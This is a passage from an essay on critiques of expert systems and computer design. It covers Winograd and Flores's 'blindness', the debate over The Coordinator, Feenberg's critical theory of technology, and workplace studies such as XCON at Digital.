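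In her review of the book, the psychologist Claire O'Malley (1988, *Book Reviews*) could not tell whether Winograd and Flores thought a full statement of the background was logically impossible or merely impractical. The difference matters a lot to designers, because if it is only impractical, a program might still hold enough of the background to be useful for most purposes.

The book's account of cognition comes from the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, who had studied vision in frogs. A frog's eye responds strongly to small, dark, moving spots, and an observer may say that the frog has a representation of a fly. Maturana thought the representation was part of the observer's description and not something the frog used. Light triggers a change in the frog's nervous system, but the system's own structure determines what that change is. The structure suits a world with flies because it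 developed in one. O'Malley explains that Maturana attributed any match between an animal and its surroundings to their shared history, and didn't think learning consisted of storing representations.

This is the most speculative part of the argument, and the case against expert systems does not depend on it. Someone who believes that brains contain representations can still agree that a written rule leaves out most of what its reader needs to know.

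Heidegger's example of hammering connects the philosophy to design. A carpenter driving in a nail pays no attention to the hammer and doesn't need a description of it. If the head works loose, the hammer becomes an object with properties, such as its weight and the fit of its handle. Winograd and Flores called this kind of interruption a breakdown. People notice and describe things mainly when smooth activity fails, and they describe whatever mattered to that failure.

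The designer of a program has to choose a description in advance and build it in. Winograd and Flores used the term "blindness" for what the system's description leaves out. They thought even cleverer designers could not avoid it, because any description picks out some features and ignores the rest. But designers can think about where breakdowns are likely and make sure people can deal with them.

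### Blindness in expert systems

Winograd illustrates the problem in *Thinking Machines* with a doctor who asks a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" If they are about to examine the patient, the doctor wants to know whether she is eating at that moment. If she is in hospital for anorexia, the doctor is probably asking whether she has eaten enough in the past day. After surgery, the question may be whether she has taken any food by mouth. The nurse normally answers the intended question without noticing its other possible meanings.

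An expert system has a single symbol for "eating", so it has the same trouble MYCIN had with an "adequate" dose. Programmers can replace the symbol with several narrower ones, or add a rule for which meaning applies when. But this leads to the regress of rules that the Dreyfus brothers described, and programmers will write such rules only for the confusions they anticipate.

Other failures come from circumstances nobody thought of. A program that advises on acid spills may have no rule for rain coming through the roof or for a mislabelled bottle. Builders hoped that enough rules would cover such cases in combination. CADUCEUS, which grew out of INTERNIST-I, had 6,500 rules and 500 disease profiles after fifteen years of work. According to a report that Winograd cites, it gave the right diagnosis in only 75% of carefully selected test cases, and its medical expert believed that adding another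 50 diseases would make it practical. Winograd doubted that such additions would solve the problem. A wrong answer may come from a chance combination of rules that are each useful elsewhere, so it is often unclear which rule to change.

He also thought that expert systems hide the human error they are supposed to remove. A nuclear plant with an automatic controller will not fail because an operator fell asleep, but it may fail because a knowledge engineer never considered what to do if a fault occurs while the emergency system is being tested and the backup is out of order.

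At the 1985 panel in Los Angeles, Winograd had warned of "the trivialization of expertise". His lecture gives an example of how this might happen. Suppose a hospital uses a medical program to review its doctors. The program checks only the aspects of care that its designers described. Doctors whose pay or promotion depends on the review will gradually do more of what it checks. This can happen even if nobody believes that the program is an expert, and it could easily happen with a very good program.

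The computer scientist Peter Denning applied the same ideas to the designer in *Blindness in Designing Intelligent Systems* (1988), a report from a research institute at NASA's Ames Research Center. He distinguished things you know you don't know, which you can look up, from things you don't know you are missing, which no one can write a rule for. A diagnostic program written before anyone understood the immune system could not deal with immune diseases, and testing it against the medical knowledge of the time would not reveal the gap.

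Denning's other example is a robot that hits home runs in baseball. A designer who treats this as a problem to solve will try to calculate the path of the ball and the swing that meets it. Professional players describe hitting a home run by saying something like "the ball was just hanging in the air". This is useless as instructions for a programmer, but Denning thought it pointed to a different design, in which the robot swings at many pitches, observes the results and builds up experience. He noted that researchers were already making progress with speech recognition in this way, after rules for turning sound into text had failed.

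This was a good prediction, and it limits the argument. Winograd himself accepted that the problems of blindness and narrow scope need not apply to a system that developed through experience. Language models can usually tell from the surrounding notes what the doctor meant by a question about eating. The point about reviewing doctors holds up better, because a model that reads hospital records still depends on what the staff chose to record, and a hospital still has to decide which results count as good care.

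### How AI researchers responded

Most of the field dismissed the book as a polemic, according to *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence* (West and Travis, 1991). The field's main journal, *Artificial Intelligence*, took it more seriously, publishing four reviews and a response from Winograd and Flores in 1987. *Contemplating Minds* (Clancey, Smoliar and Stefik, 1994) later reprinted the exchange. Mark Stefik and Daniel Bobrow, who developed programming tools for AI at Xerox, wrote one review together. The logician André Vellino, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and William Clancey wrote the others. Clancey had worked on MYCIN and its successors, so he was one of the people the book criticised, but he subtitled his review "a favorable interpretation".

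 when Clancey (1986) issued it as a Stanford report, *Review of Winograd and Flores' understanding computers and cognition*.

According to a summary of *On understanding computers and cognition*, Winograd and Flores responded by treating the reviewers' disagreement as an example of their thesis, since readers with different backgrounds had found different things in the same text. That may be true, but an author could say it about any criticism, so it does little to settle who was right.

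John McCarthy, who wanted to give programs common sense in logical form, wrote a short, irritable note on the subject, *Winograd's vagueness* (1986). He offers to defend the rationalistic approach if Winograd will present an actual attack on it. He admits that some of the book's examples, including the water in the refrigerator, are hard for existing methods. He thinks they call for better formal reasoning that can withdraw a conclusion when new facts arrive, and perhaps for a formal treatment of context. Winograd would answer that rules about context need a context too. McCarthy could reply that a program needs only enough context to get the answer right, and the later success of language models favours him on this.

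O'Malley was more sympathetic to the project but thought Winograd and Flores had attacked a straw man. She wrote that few researchers would deny that language relies on shared assumptions, and that words still have to refer to the world at some point.

A more awkward objection, close to Randall Davis's reply at the 1985 panel, is that people are blind too. Winograd and Flores could hardly deny this, because they hold that everyone interprets from within a background they can't fully inspect. Denning says that much of the blindness in programs begins in the people who design them. But he thinks people, unlike programs, can recognise a breakdown and describe the situation in a new way, as medical researchers eventually did with the immune system.

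Denning rejects the suggestion that a program might learn to find its own blind spots and rewrite its rules, because it assumes that rules can describe human creativity, which is the point in dispute. But ruling such programs out requires assuming that rules can't describe it. We need tests like Epoch's to find out whether a system can tell that its own description has failed.

### Programs as bureaucrats

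In *Thinking Machines*, Winograd argued that the techniques of artificial intelligence are to the mind what bureaucracy is to dealings between people. He meant this partly as praise, and the comparison does not depend on any claim about what a program could never do. Max Weber had admired bureaucracy for its speed, precision and consistency, and for keeping officials' personal feelings out of their work. Bureaucracies gain these benefits by replacing judgement with explicit rules. Expert systems promised the same benefits for the same reason, and they worked best where bureaucracies do, in stable, repetitive conditions with few exceptions.

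Bureaucracies and rule-following programs also share faults. In a study of organisations that Winograd quotes, James March and Herbert Simon found that officials who absorb the rules become rigid and have more trouble with their clients. Winograd enjoyed the irony that Simon, a founder of AI, expected rule-following machines to be adaptable. Sociologists after Weber also found that offices function largely because the staff know things that aren't in the rules and help each other work around them. An office that ran only on its written procedures would soon be in difficulty, and Winograd expected the same of a program.

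Winograd worried most about a loss of responsibility. A clerk says, "I just follow the rules," and the user of an expert system can defer to the knowledge base in the same way. "The result belongs to no one," Winograd concluded, because the person who wrote a rule can't be committed to its effects in a situation nobody foresaw, and the person who applies it didn't write it and may not know how the program reached its answer.

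I would be easy to read this as a case for fewer rules.

 

But people who depend on an office may have good reason to want its officials bound by rules, especially if the officials dislike them. Winograd's narrower complaint is that bureaucracies and expert systems both make it easy for everyone involved to avoid responsibility for a result. He thinks somebody should take responsibility for each one.

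### Speaking as a commitment

Winograd and Flores used a theory of language to explain what it means to stand behind a result. The British philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that people use some sentences to act rather than to describe. If a manager with the right authority says "You're hired," the listener now has a job. John Searle extended the idea to ordinary acts such as asking and agreeing. Jürgen Habermas went further, arguing that even a plain statement of fact commits the speaker. If you tell me there is water in the refrigerator, I can hold you to it, and you owe me an explanation if I find only an aubergine.

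On this view, someone who makes a promise lets other people count on them and accepts that those people may complain if nothing happens. To do this, the speaker must belong to a community whose members can demand reasons, refuse to trust the speaker again or impose a penalty. A program can print "I will send it on Friday", but it does not belong to such a community. Winograd and Flores therefore held that a program cannot make a commitment, however fluent it becomes. It can only convey the commitments of the people who built it or put it to use, and those people remain responsible for its words.

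A Canadian case from 2024 illustrates this. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement fare after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him.

One could object that companies make commitments without being people, and that the law might one day give programs a similar status. Speech act theory does not clearly rule this out. But a company has money to lose and directors whom a court can question, and owners could use a program with neither to avoid their obligations. The argument therefore seems stronger as a reason not to let programs make commitments than as a proof that they never could. In statements since 2024, Winograd has returned to the question of where AI should not be used.

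The claim that responsibility stays with people is in some tension with Winograd's remark that the result belongs to no one. The two are consistent if the claim is about who *ought* to answer for a program and the remark is about what tends to happen. In that case, someone has to arrange the work so that a particular person can understand the result and is expected to defend it, because announcing that people remain responsible isn't enough.

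### A request and its answers

If language is mainly a way of making commitments, a computer can be useful without understanding any of it. Winograd called the computer a language machine and compared it with writing, which also stores and transmits what people say. The book applies this idea to management. Winograd and Flores thought the hard part of a manager's job was working out which alternatives were relevant, whereas theories of rational decision describe a manager as choosing the best of several alternatives. Managers work out the alternatives largely by talking to people, and much of that talk consists of making requests and agreeing to them.

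The book sets out the pattern of such exchanges in a diagram called the "conversation for action". Its circles stand for the states that a conversation can be in, and its arrows for the speech acts that move it from one state to another. Suppose that Maria, a sales manager, needs the March travel costs from Tom, an accountant:

1. Maria makes a request. She asks for the figures by noon on Thursday.
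2. Tom promises to send them. He could instead decline, which would end the conversation, or make a counter-offer of Friday. Maria could then accept Friday, propose another time or drop the request.
3. Tom sends the figures and reports that the job is complete. Until he does, he can still go back on his promise and Maria can still cancel.
4. Maria accepts the report and declares that she is satisfied, which closes the conversation. If the figures leave out one of the sales offices, she can reject the report, and Tom's promise is open again.

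The conversation ends when Maria accepts the figures, not when Tom sends them. Ordinary electronic mail had no way to represent this. Denning says most mail systems treated a conversation as a series of messages and acknowledgements, because that is all an observer can see. The diagram adds what the two people are now obliged to do for each other. It contains nothing about travel costs and can't determine whether Tom's figures are good enough, so Maria has to judge them herself.

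The Coordinator, a program sold by Flores's company Action Technologies, put the diagram into electronic mail. Maria would choose "request" from a menu, type her message in ordinary English and enter the date. When Tom replied, the program offered him the possible next moves, such as promising, declining or making a counter-offer. It tracked the conversation so either of them could look up which promises were outstanding and when they were due. The program never tried to interpret the messages. *Do Categories Have Politics?* (Suchman, 1993) quotes passages from the book in which Winograd and Flores say they want to make users aware of the structure of their conversations, and report that people managing large software projects said the program had greatly improved their productivity.

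O'Malley saw a contradiction in the design. According to the book, people in a conversation that is going well don't notice its structure, just as the carpenter doesn't notice the hammer. The Coordinator made its users stop and classify every message. This is a fair criticism of the program as an example of the theory, but the program could still have been useful. Work between people who rarely meet goes wrong often enough that a visible record of promises may be worth the interruption.

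### Did The Coordinator impose discipline?

Suchman objected on political grounds. By labelling a message as a request or a promise, users turned their intentions into a record that others could later hold against them. Suchman argued that the program therefore brought "an agenda of discipline and control" into the office. She drew on the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied why teenagers with cars invented elaborate categories such as "hotrodder". Adults had put them in the category of teenagers, and the new names let them decide who belonged and how members should behave. Suchman thought that office workers also had good ways of describing what they said to each other, and she asked what was wrong with these and who had decided to replace them.

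She also doubted that the labels were accurate. Researchers who record real conversations find that speakers adjust what they mean as they go, in response to the listener. Having to label an intention in advance fixes it when it would normally stay open. Tom, for example, might have told Maria in the corridor that he would see what he could do, a vague answer that is useful to someone who can't easily refuse a manager. In the system he can choose "Decline" from the menu, but that leaves a record of his refusal.

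Suchman found support in a 1988 article in which Flores, Winograd and two colleagues wrote that The Coordinator had been most successful where users were confident of their own position and power. She took this to mean that the program reproduced whatever order already existed. She also cited field studies in which people used some of its features and ignored others. As she partly recognised, those studies make the program look less oppressive, because users could avoid some of the discipline it imposed.

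Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, answered with the story of his grandfather's business. At first his grandfather kept the money in his pocket, which worked well while he had only one or two employees. As the business grew, he and the tax authorities needed proper accounts. Nobody thinks bookkeeping captures everything about a business, but people who never meet can't trade or work together reliably if each keeps accounts in their own way. Winograd thought large organisations needed a shared record of promises for the same reason. The categories were meant as a tool for building such records, not as a full theory of conversation.

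He also conceded that The Coordinator and its successors had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large manufacturing division than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. People generally welcomed the structure where forms and procedures already governed the work, but found it an imposition where they were used to informal mail. He agreed that designers could describe work successfully only if the people who did it took part. He called it "a dangerous form of blindness" to believe that any representation captures what matters to people in a situation.

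Suchman (1995), in *Speech Acts and Voices*, replied that she had never objected to categories as such, but wanted to know who defined them and on whose behalf. She argued that when Winograd wrote of "effective" coordination, he was speaking as a manager would, and that people in an organisation have different interests and may disagree about what counts as effective. She objected to presenting the managerial point of view as everyone's, though she didn't think it was oppressive in itself. She acknowledged that she had criticised what the designers wrote and had not studied people using the program.

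The evidence on both sides is thin, mostly a few field reports and the designers' own experience. Winograd is convincing on the need for shared records. But his account of where the program succeeded supports Suchman more than he seems to notice, because the program did best where people were already under the discipline she described. His bookkeeping example also leaves her main question open, because tax authorities, lenders and owners fought for a long time over the rules of accounting, and clerks had little say in them.

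The Coordinator left the meaning of every message to the people who wrote and read it, as Winograd and Flores had intended. But every message had to be one of a fixed set of types, which the designers had chosen before anyone used the system. Feenberg, who later drew on the book for his own theory of technology, was more interested in how such choices are made and who gets to make them.

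## Does the design of computers decide who is in control?

Andrew Feenberg, who studied under the philosopher Herbert Marcuse in the 1960s, thinks the designers of a computer system have a lot of influence over who controls its users. He first made this argument in the article *Post-industrial discourses* (1990), reworked it for his book *Critical Theory of Technology* (1991), and revised it heavily in *Transforming Technology* (2002). He begins the 1991 book by rejecting two views of technology because neither leaves much room for asking who chose a design and why.

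The more common view, which Feenberg calls instrumental theory, is that technology consists of neutral tools. It holds that a steam turbine works equally well in a capitalist and a socialist country, and that engineers everywhere can judge it by its efficiency. People who hold this view may still refuse to use a device for religious reasons, or restrict it to protect a river, but they expect this to reduce efficiency and don't expect a different design to remove the conflict between efficiency and their other values.

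Feenberg associates substantive theory with Martin Heidegger and the French writer Jacques Ellul. It holds that technology is a whole way of life, which spreads until people treat everything, themselves included, as material to manage. Feenberg finds this more believable than it sounds, and gives the example of fast food. If eating is just a way of taking in calories, a burger in the car is an improvement on a family dinner. But the dinner also brought the family together every evening, and they may lose that without deciding to give it up. He objects that the theory leaves people nothing to do except retreat to a simpler life.

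On both views, people can accept or reject technology, but they can't change it. Feenberg thinks that engineers can usually build several workable machines from the same knowledge, and that it matters who chooses among them.

### How a social choice becomes a specification

American steamboats of the early nineteenth century often blew up because their boilers weakened with age or their crews pushed them too hard. Feenberg's *Democratic Rationalization* describes how long it took to make them safer. Philadelphia consulted experts on safer designs in 1816, and in 1837 the Franklin Institute sent Congress detailed recommendations. Boat owners objected to the cost, and Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852, by which time about 5,000 people had died. Accidents fell sharply once the law required changes such as thicker walls and safety valves. People eventually saw these features as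 part of what a boiler is, rather than as expensive extras.

Feenberg uses the term "technical code" for a rule of this kind, which expresses a social decision as a technical specification. An engineer who follows the boiler code needs to know how thick the wall should be, but doesn't need to know that anyone argued about it.

In *Transforming Technology*, Feenberg argues that much of the technology of capitalist societies follows a more general code, by which managers prefer designs that preserve their freedom to make later decisions. His standard example is the assembly line, where the machinery sets the pace for workers who have no stake in the firm's success. He thinks the same invention might not have looked like progress in a workers' cooperative, where people had their own reasons to work hard.

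Feenberg finds bias in how designers combine neutral parts, such as the belts and gears of an assembly line, and in where employers install them. He calls this formal bias, to distinguish it from ordinary prejudice. Suppose a computer marks a school test using the same key for every paper, but the questions assume things that children from one background are much more likely to know. The result is unfair, although every child gets equal treatment. An expert system can have the same fault even when it applies its rules correctly.

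The boiler case is good evidence that a public decision can change a design, but it doesn't show that managers choose designs to protect their own power. For that claim, Feenberg relies partly on the historian David Noble, who studied automatic machine tools in postwar America. One method, record-playback, recorded a skilled machinist's movements and repeated them. Industry instead adopted numerical control, which used instructions that a programmer could write in an office. Noble argued that managers and the Air Force favoured it partly because it took control away from the shop floor. But numerical control could also cut complicated aircraft parts that a machinist would have struggled to make by hand. It is hard to say how much each reason mattered, and the same problem affects Feenberg's argument whenever the design that suits managers also has a technical advantage.

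### Operational autonomy and the margin of manoeuvre

Feenberg calls the managers' freedom operational autonomy. It is the power to choose the procedures and devices that govern other people's work without having to consider those people's preferences, local custom or the effects on anyone outside the firm. Managers have this power because of their position, whether they are kind or harsh. In a later restatement, *Critical Constructivism*, he explains that a business can exercise it with no aim beyond financial success, whereas a school is supposed to educate people. He adds that this difference disappears when officials run schools by test scores and rankings.

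The people under this control have a smaller freedom, which Feenberg calls the margin of manoeuvre. No plan covers everything that happens in a workplace, so managers depend on staff to improvise, and staff can use that dependence for their own purposes. They may slow the pace, cover for a colleague or find a better way to do the job. Feenberg borrows the French scholar Michel de Certeau's example of workers who use their employer's tools and materials to make things for themselves. He doesn't assume that any of this is rebellion. A firm can make a worker's shortcut compulsory, but if managers have to keep compromising over a long period, how the workplace runs may gradually change.

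He then states two principles about new technology:

- The conservation of hierarchy: an organisation can generally introduce new technology in a way that keeps the existing hierarchy in place.
- Democratic rationalisation: people can often use new technology to weaken that hierarchy.

The second name is deliberately provocative. Max Weber used "rationalisation" for the growth of calculation and control, which he expected to end in an "iron cage" of bureaucracy. Feenberg thought a society could become more rational in its use of technology by spreading control more widely.

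His example of the conservation of hierarchy is computerised record-keeping. Suppose the clerks in an office keep their own paper files. A supervisor who wants to know how many cases each clerk closed this week has to ask. When the office moves to a shared database, the supervisor can count the cases at any moment and compare one clerk with another, while the clerks see only their own work. The chain of command is the same, but the people at the top know more. The designers could have let clerks see the office's figures as well, including how long the supervisor takes to approve things.

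The principles are claims about what can happen, so evidence from a single office could not disprove either of them. They are more useful as questions to ask about a new system than as predictions.

### Automaton or medium

Feenberg thought the computer could be developed in both ways. A computer carries out a program that somebody outside it has written, which resembles how a hierarchical organisation runs. Computer professionals, in his view, had built this resemblance into their technical code. They saw the computer as an automaton that executes a plan installed in it, and looked for jobs in which it could replace or direct people. Expert systems that replace specialists belong to this tradition.

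Computers can also carry messages between people. Feenberg thought that designers who treated them as a medium of communication would build different systems, in which groups could share what they knew and organise themselves. He took much of this from Winograd and Flores, who argued for tools that support conversation, and he wanted to extend their argument into politics. He also drew on Larry Hirschhorn and Shoshana Zuboff, who had studied automated workplaces and thought automated systems ran better when workers understood them.

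Feenberg also suggests why designers kept trying to build automata when the results were so often disappointing. An engineer who expects a perfect system sees the staff as a source of errors and tries to design a system that doesn't need them. Managers like this idea too, because a factory without workers would have no labour disputes. Feenberg also cites the French theorist Jean Baudrillard, who thought people were fascinated by things that work by themselves, even when making them automatic made them more fragile. This account plausibly explains some of the enthusiasm for expert systems in the 1980s, but it doesn't show that this enthusiasm made the programs fail. Firms also automate work to save money.

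He compared expert systems to word processors. A word processor helps somebody write a letter without containing any knowledge of its subject. He thought an expert system was likewise an aid for a specific task within a professional's own work, and that it made little sense to treat it as a mind.

Comparing expert systems with word processors would change what counts as an improvement. A designer who made this comparison might care more about MYCIN's WHY command, or about letting a hospital's doctors change the rules themselves, than about adding rules.

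Unlike a word processor, an expert system recommends what to do. If a hospital requires its doctors to explain in writing why they ignored a recommendation, the program will influence their decisions, however modestly its designers describe it. Feenberg's comparison of the two is better as advice about how to build and use expert systems than as a description of what they do. It is also slightly dated, since word processors can now draft letters.

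### Conferencing at Digital and chat on Minitel

Feenberg's main example of the computer as a medium is Digital Equipment Corporation, the company that used XCON. In the mid-1980s it had 125,000 employees around the world on one computer network. In 1986 its engineers wrote VAX Notes, a program for written group discussions that people could join whenever they had time. They meant it for project teams, but Feenberg reports that it grew to 15,000 discussions with tens of thousands of members. The company chose not to control what people discussed. Employees with multiple sclerosis had a group, as did sports players and executives who reviewed restaurants abroad.

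A leading design engineer and some colleagues started a discussion about Heidegger because they no longer believed their profession's assumptions about how people think, and they hoped his account of action would help them design better equipment. Feenberg saw this as technical staff using their margin of manoeuvre to question their own technical code.

The case shows that a network built for sharing files and tasks could support a community that no manager had planned. But the conditions were unusually good. The employees had the equipment and understood it, and the firm already encouraged people to work across departments. The firm also sold VAX Notes to customers, so it had little to lose by tolerating the community. Feenberg himself wrote as someone involved in the technology, since in 1981 he had helped design what he describes as the first online educational programme.

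The French Minitel network is a better test, because its users went against the plan. In the early 1980s the state telephone company began giving subscribers small terminals, eventually about six million, so that households could look things up in databases. Feenberg found that the planners ranked communication between people low among the network's functions, when they mentioned it at all, and that the equipment was poorly suited to it. Hackers opened the network to messages anyway, and chat soon became one of its main uses.

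The company's own design choices partly caused this. Feenberg's *Democratic Rationalization* explains that the company feared people would reject anything resembling office equipment, so it made the terminal look like a telephone accessory. Some users reasonably concluded that they should be able to talk to each other on it. Many used it for anonymous conversation in search of companionship or sex.

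Minitel shows that users can change a technology's purpose after its engineers think they have settled it. This is what Feenberg means by democratic rationalisation, and here it involved ordinary households as well as computer professionals. It is less clear that this weakened the hierarchy. The telephone company still owned the network, set the charges and made money from the minutes people spent chatting.

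### Habermas and the neutrality of technical action

Feenberg's most important disagreement is with Jürgen Habermas, who worried about the spread of technical decision-making but did not think the machines themselves were the problem. In a 1968 essay, *Technology and Science as "Ideology"*, Habermas replied to Marcuse, who had hoped that a freer society would develop a different kind of technology. Habermas called technology a project "of the human species as a whole". *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory* (Oraldi, 2023) explains that he thought of tools as extending the body's functions, as spectacles improve sight and a hammer adds strength to the arm. On this view, tools do much the same thing in every society, so technology does not belong to any particular class or period.

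Habermas distinguished work, in which people look for effective means to an end, from interaction, in which they try to reach an understanding with each other. He considered technical action neutral within work but harmful when it spreads into everyday life with other people, a process he later called the colonisation of the lifeworld. On this view, a program that schedules furnace repairs raises no political concern, but a program should not decide which parent a child lives with, however well it works.

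Feenberg (1996), in *Marcuse or Habermas*, accepts that technology needs boundaries but denies that it is neutral inside them. Efficiency is always the ratio of a process's output to its input, but someone must decide what to count before calculating it. The furnace program may minimise only the company's repair costs, or it may also count the nights fitters spend away from their families and the smoke drifting over neighbouring houses. These choices would produce different schedules, each efficient by its own measure.

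Habermas could reply that somebody has to apply every principle, and that a biased application is no argument against the principle. Feenberg anticipates this and gives a good answer. If an official applies a rule of fairness only to people he likes, he violates the rule itself. But a new machine may raise profits while making the work more painful, without violating any technical principle. The objection has to come from outside engineering, and people are less likely to raise it if they believe that the design was neutral.

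One of his weaker illustrations is Langdon Winner's story that the New York planner Robert Moses specified road bridges too low for buses, which kept poor people away from the beaches on Long Island. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later pointed out that the rules already kept buses off the parkways, so the height of the bridges may have made little difference. The story still shows how easily a critic can read an intention into a design.

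Oraldi defends part of Habermas's position, arguing that people in every society have used tools to control their surroundings and that this is compatible with particular tools serving particular interests. Habermas went wrong by treating technology as nothing more than technical reasoning. Oraldi also argues that Feenberg is closer to Habermas than he thinks, because Feenberg too starts from a basic relation of control and then adds a social layer. Oraldi calls the result "a less naive instrumentalism". This criticism seems fair, but it damages Feenberg's general philosophy more than his argument about computers, which requires only that designers could have built them differently.

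### How far can people steer technology?

In *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, Iain Thomson (2000) objects that Feenberg makes Heidegger too much of a fatalist. Heidegger's advice was to use devices while remaining able to let go of them. Thomson's example is the Amish, some of whom leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls don't interrupt their life together. The Amish may try a new device for years before deciding whether the community should keep it.

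This is a case of people controlling technology together without designing any of it, which Feenberg's emphasis on design makes easy to miss. But this kind of control depends on being free to say no, and a clerk can't refuse to use the office's case-management system.

Thomson also thinks Feenberg wavers about how much people can achieve. In some places Feenberg writes as if they could direct the course of technology, and in others as if they could only recognise improvements and support them when they happen. Feenberg hopes that separate campaigns, by AIDS patients, environmentalists and Minitel hackers among others, will eventually converge into one movement for democratic design. Thomson doubts this because egalitarian groups tend to split.

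In a footnote in 2000, Thomson remarked that Feenberg defended the internet's democratic potential but paid less attention to its political dangers. The criticism could easily have seemed minor at the time.

### Who decides?

Feenberg has since conceded much of the point. In *Critical Constructivism* he writes that a few large corporations, such as Google, Amazon and Facebook, now control the internet, which once improved public debate. He blames their control directly for the spread of surveillance and targeted advertising. His own theory explains this rather well. The companies have operational autonomy over the platforms, and they have used it to choose designs that collect personal data and so strengthen their position.

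The contrast between automaton and medium doesn't easily fit large internet platforms. The internet is still a medium, and people now talk to each other through computers far more than they did in 2002. But a large platform is also an automaton. Its programs rank what everybody posts according to aims the owner has set, and users can't inspect or change them. The same system can therefore be a medium for its users and an instrument of command for its owner, so knowing that people communicate through a computer doesn't tell us who controls it.

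In *Transforming Technology*, Feenberg defended the political value of online talk with an analogy. If the head of a university banned all unofficial conversation on campus, students and staff would rightly call this undemocratic, because it would reduce them to their official functions and make it very hard to organise a complaint. This is a strong argument for keeping channels open, but the head of the university can still turn down any complaint the students organise.

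In both of Feenberg's cases, companies seem to have kept control of the major decisions. Digital cut tens of thousands of jobs in the early 1990s, and Compaq bought it in 1998. Nothing in Feenberg's account suggests that Digital's 15,000 discussion groups gave employees a vote on the cuts or the sale. Minitel's users had changed the purpose of the network, but the telephone company decided when to close it, and did so in 2012.

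To find out who decides, we have to look beyond the computer's design and ask, for example, who can change the program's rules, see its records, reverse a result or remove the people in charge. Feenberg's later work partly does this by distinguishing control from above, control from below, in which people choose whoever coordinates their work, and collegial control, in which skilled staff keep some independence and have a formal right to advise. A discussion system could serve any of these.

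Feenberg also describes how people outside an organisation can influence a design. In Flint, Michigan, residents noticed that their tap water looked and smelled wrong, and a scientist helping them tested it and found lead. The residents could then put their complaint in terms that engineers had to deal with. Feenberg admits that such interventions almost always come after a technology is in use, and that the public sometimes gets things badly wrong, as the anti-vaccine movement does. Participatory design projects try to involve people before the rules are fixed.

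### Generative AI

A chatbot built on a large language model fits neither side of Feenberg's contrast very well. The user and the chatbot exchange messages in ordinary language, as people do through a medium, but there is usually no other person in the conversation. The developer also has a degree of operational autonomy that few factory managers ever had. It decides how to train the model, can give the model instructions that users never see, and can replace it overnight with one that behaves differently.

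Users also have a lot of freedom, since they find uses for these systems that no developer planned. Models that anyone can download and alter give them even more, and an office that runs its own copy at least doesn't have to accept a replacement it dislikes. But very few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, so most people can only modify a model that someone else has already designed and trained.

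Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried using a language model for something closer to what Habermas wanted from politics. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues describe the system, called the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements that the group might agree on, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one it expected to have the most support overall. After the members criticised that statement, the system revised it. In experiments with 5,734 people, participants tended to prefer these statements to ones written by human mediators, and group members' views often moved closer together.

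This is an impressive result, and the revised statements reflected minority criticisms as well as the majority's view. But the participants gave their reasons to the machine, not to each other. Habermas thought an agreement had authority because people had answered one another's objections, and it is unclear how much of that authority remains when a program writes a text that it predicts they will all accept. The experiment also did not settle who holds power. A town council that used such a system would still choose what to ask, whose system to buy and whether to act on the answer.

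## Did expert systems take control from the people who worked with them?

Feenberg wrote mostly about what managers could do with a computer system, but some critics in the 1980s were blunter about what managers were already doing. Edward Reed, in *Artificial intelligence, or the mechanization of work*, called the science of artificial intelligence a convenient myth and said that AI was really a technology for reorganising workplaces to give management more control. If this was true of expert systems, the people who worked with them should have ended up with less skill, or less freedom to use it. Few researchers checked whether this happened. The workplaces they studied include a computer manufacturer, a telephone helpline, British hospitals and an oil services firm, and their findings don't all agree.

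### XCON at Digital

XCON, Digital's program for configuring orders, is probably the best-known commercial expert system. Customers ordering a VAX computer from Digital had to choose every part separately, down to the cables, and many orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Before XCON, technical editors read each order, corrected it and wrote instructions for assembling the machine. Stephen Polit, a member of Digital's AI staff, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that this step had become a bottleneck and that many earlier attempts to automate it had failed.

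John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University delivered the first version of R1/XCon in 1980. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* reports that by 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. The saving came partly from faster assembly and partly from not having to give customers free components after technicians' mistakes. The figure is an estimate, and Digital had a commercial interest in a famous AI success because it sold computers to AI laboratories. If the accuracy rate held for all 80,000 orders, between 1,600 and 4,000 went wrong and people had to correct them.

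People also had to keep the rules up to date. The program had about 750 rules when it arrived, 1,000 when Digital's own engineers took over its maintenance about a year later, and 2,500 when Polit wrote. Soloway and colleagues (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, put the number at 6,200 and reported that about half of them changed every year, or about sixty a week. The rules had to allow for the new options Digital kept introducing for its machines.

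Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers who took over XCON were not AI specialists, and none knew its programming language, so they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon. Digital later trained such staff with fourteen weeks of classes and a nine-month apprenticeship. By 1987 the rules had become so hard to change that the company was writing a successor in a new language.

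Configuring computers therefore still took skilled people, but the editors' knowledge of which parts fitted together was now in a rule base maintained by engineers with different training. Digital's experts had sometimes disagreed about the best configuration, and building the program forced the company to settle these disagreements. This seems to have improved the machines customers received, but it probably also meant that editors could no longer use unusual but workable solutions.

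Some employees did see a threat. Arnold Kraft, who ran Digital's AI marketing, said in 1984 that he "fought resistance to our VAX-configuration project tooth and nail every day", and that colleagues were afraid of losing their jobs. Tom Athanasiou quotes him in *Mind Games*, a mid-1980s essay in Processed World, a San Francisco magazine whose writers were largely disaffected office workers. Readers would most like to know what happened to the technical editors, but Polit doesn't mention it, and it can't be inferred from figures for savings and rules.

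### Diagnosing copiers over the telephone

In *Expert systems in (inter)action* (2000), Jack Whalen and Erik Vinkhuyzen looked much more closely at people using such a program. They studied telephone calls in which customers reported faults in copiers and similar machines, and call-takers used an expert system to diagnose them. They write that many designers hoped a program could contain most or all of the knowledge a job required, so that the user would do little more than enter data and look up results. Under that plan, a call-taker would type in what the customer said, read out the program's questions and enter the answers.

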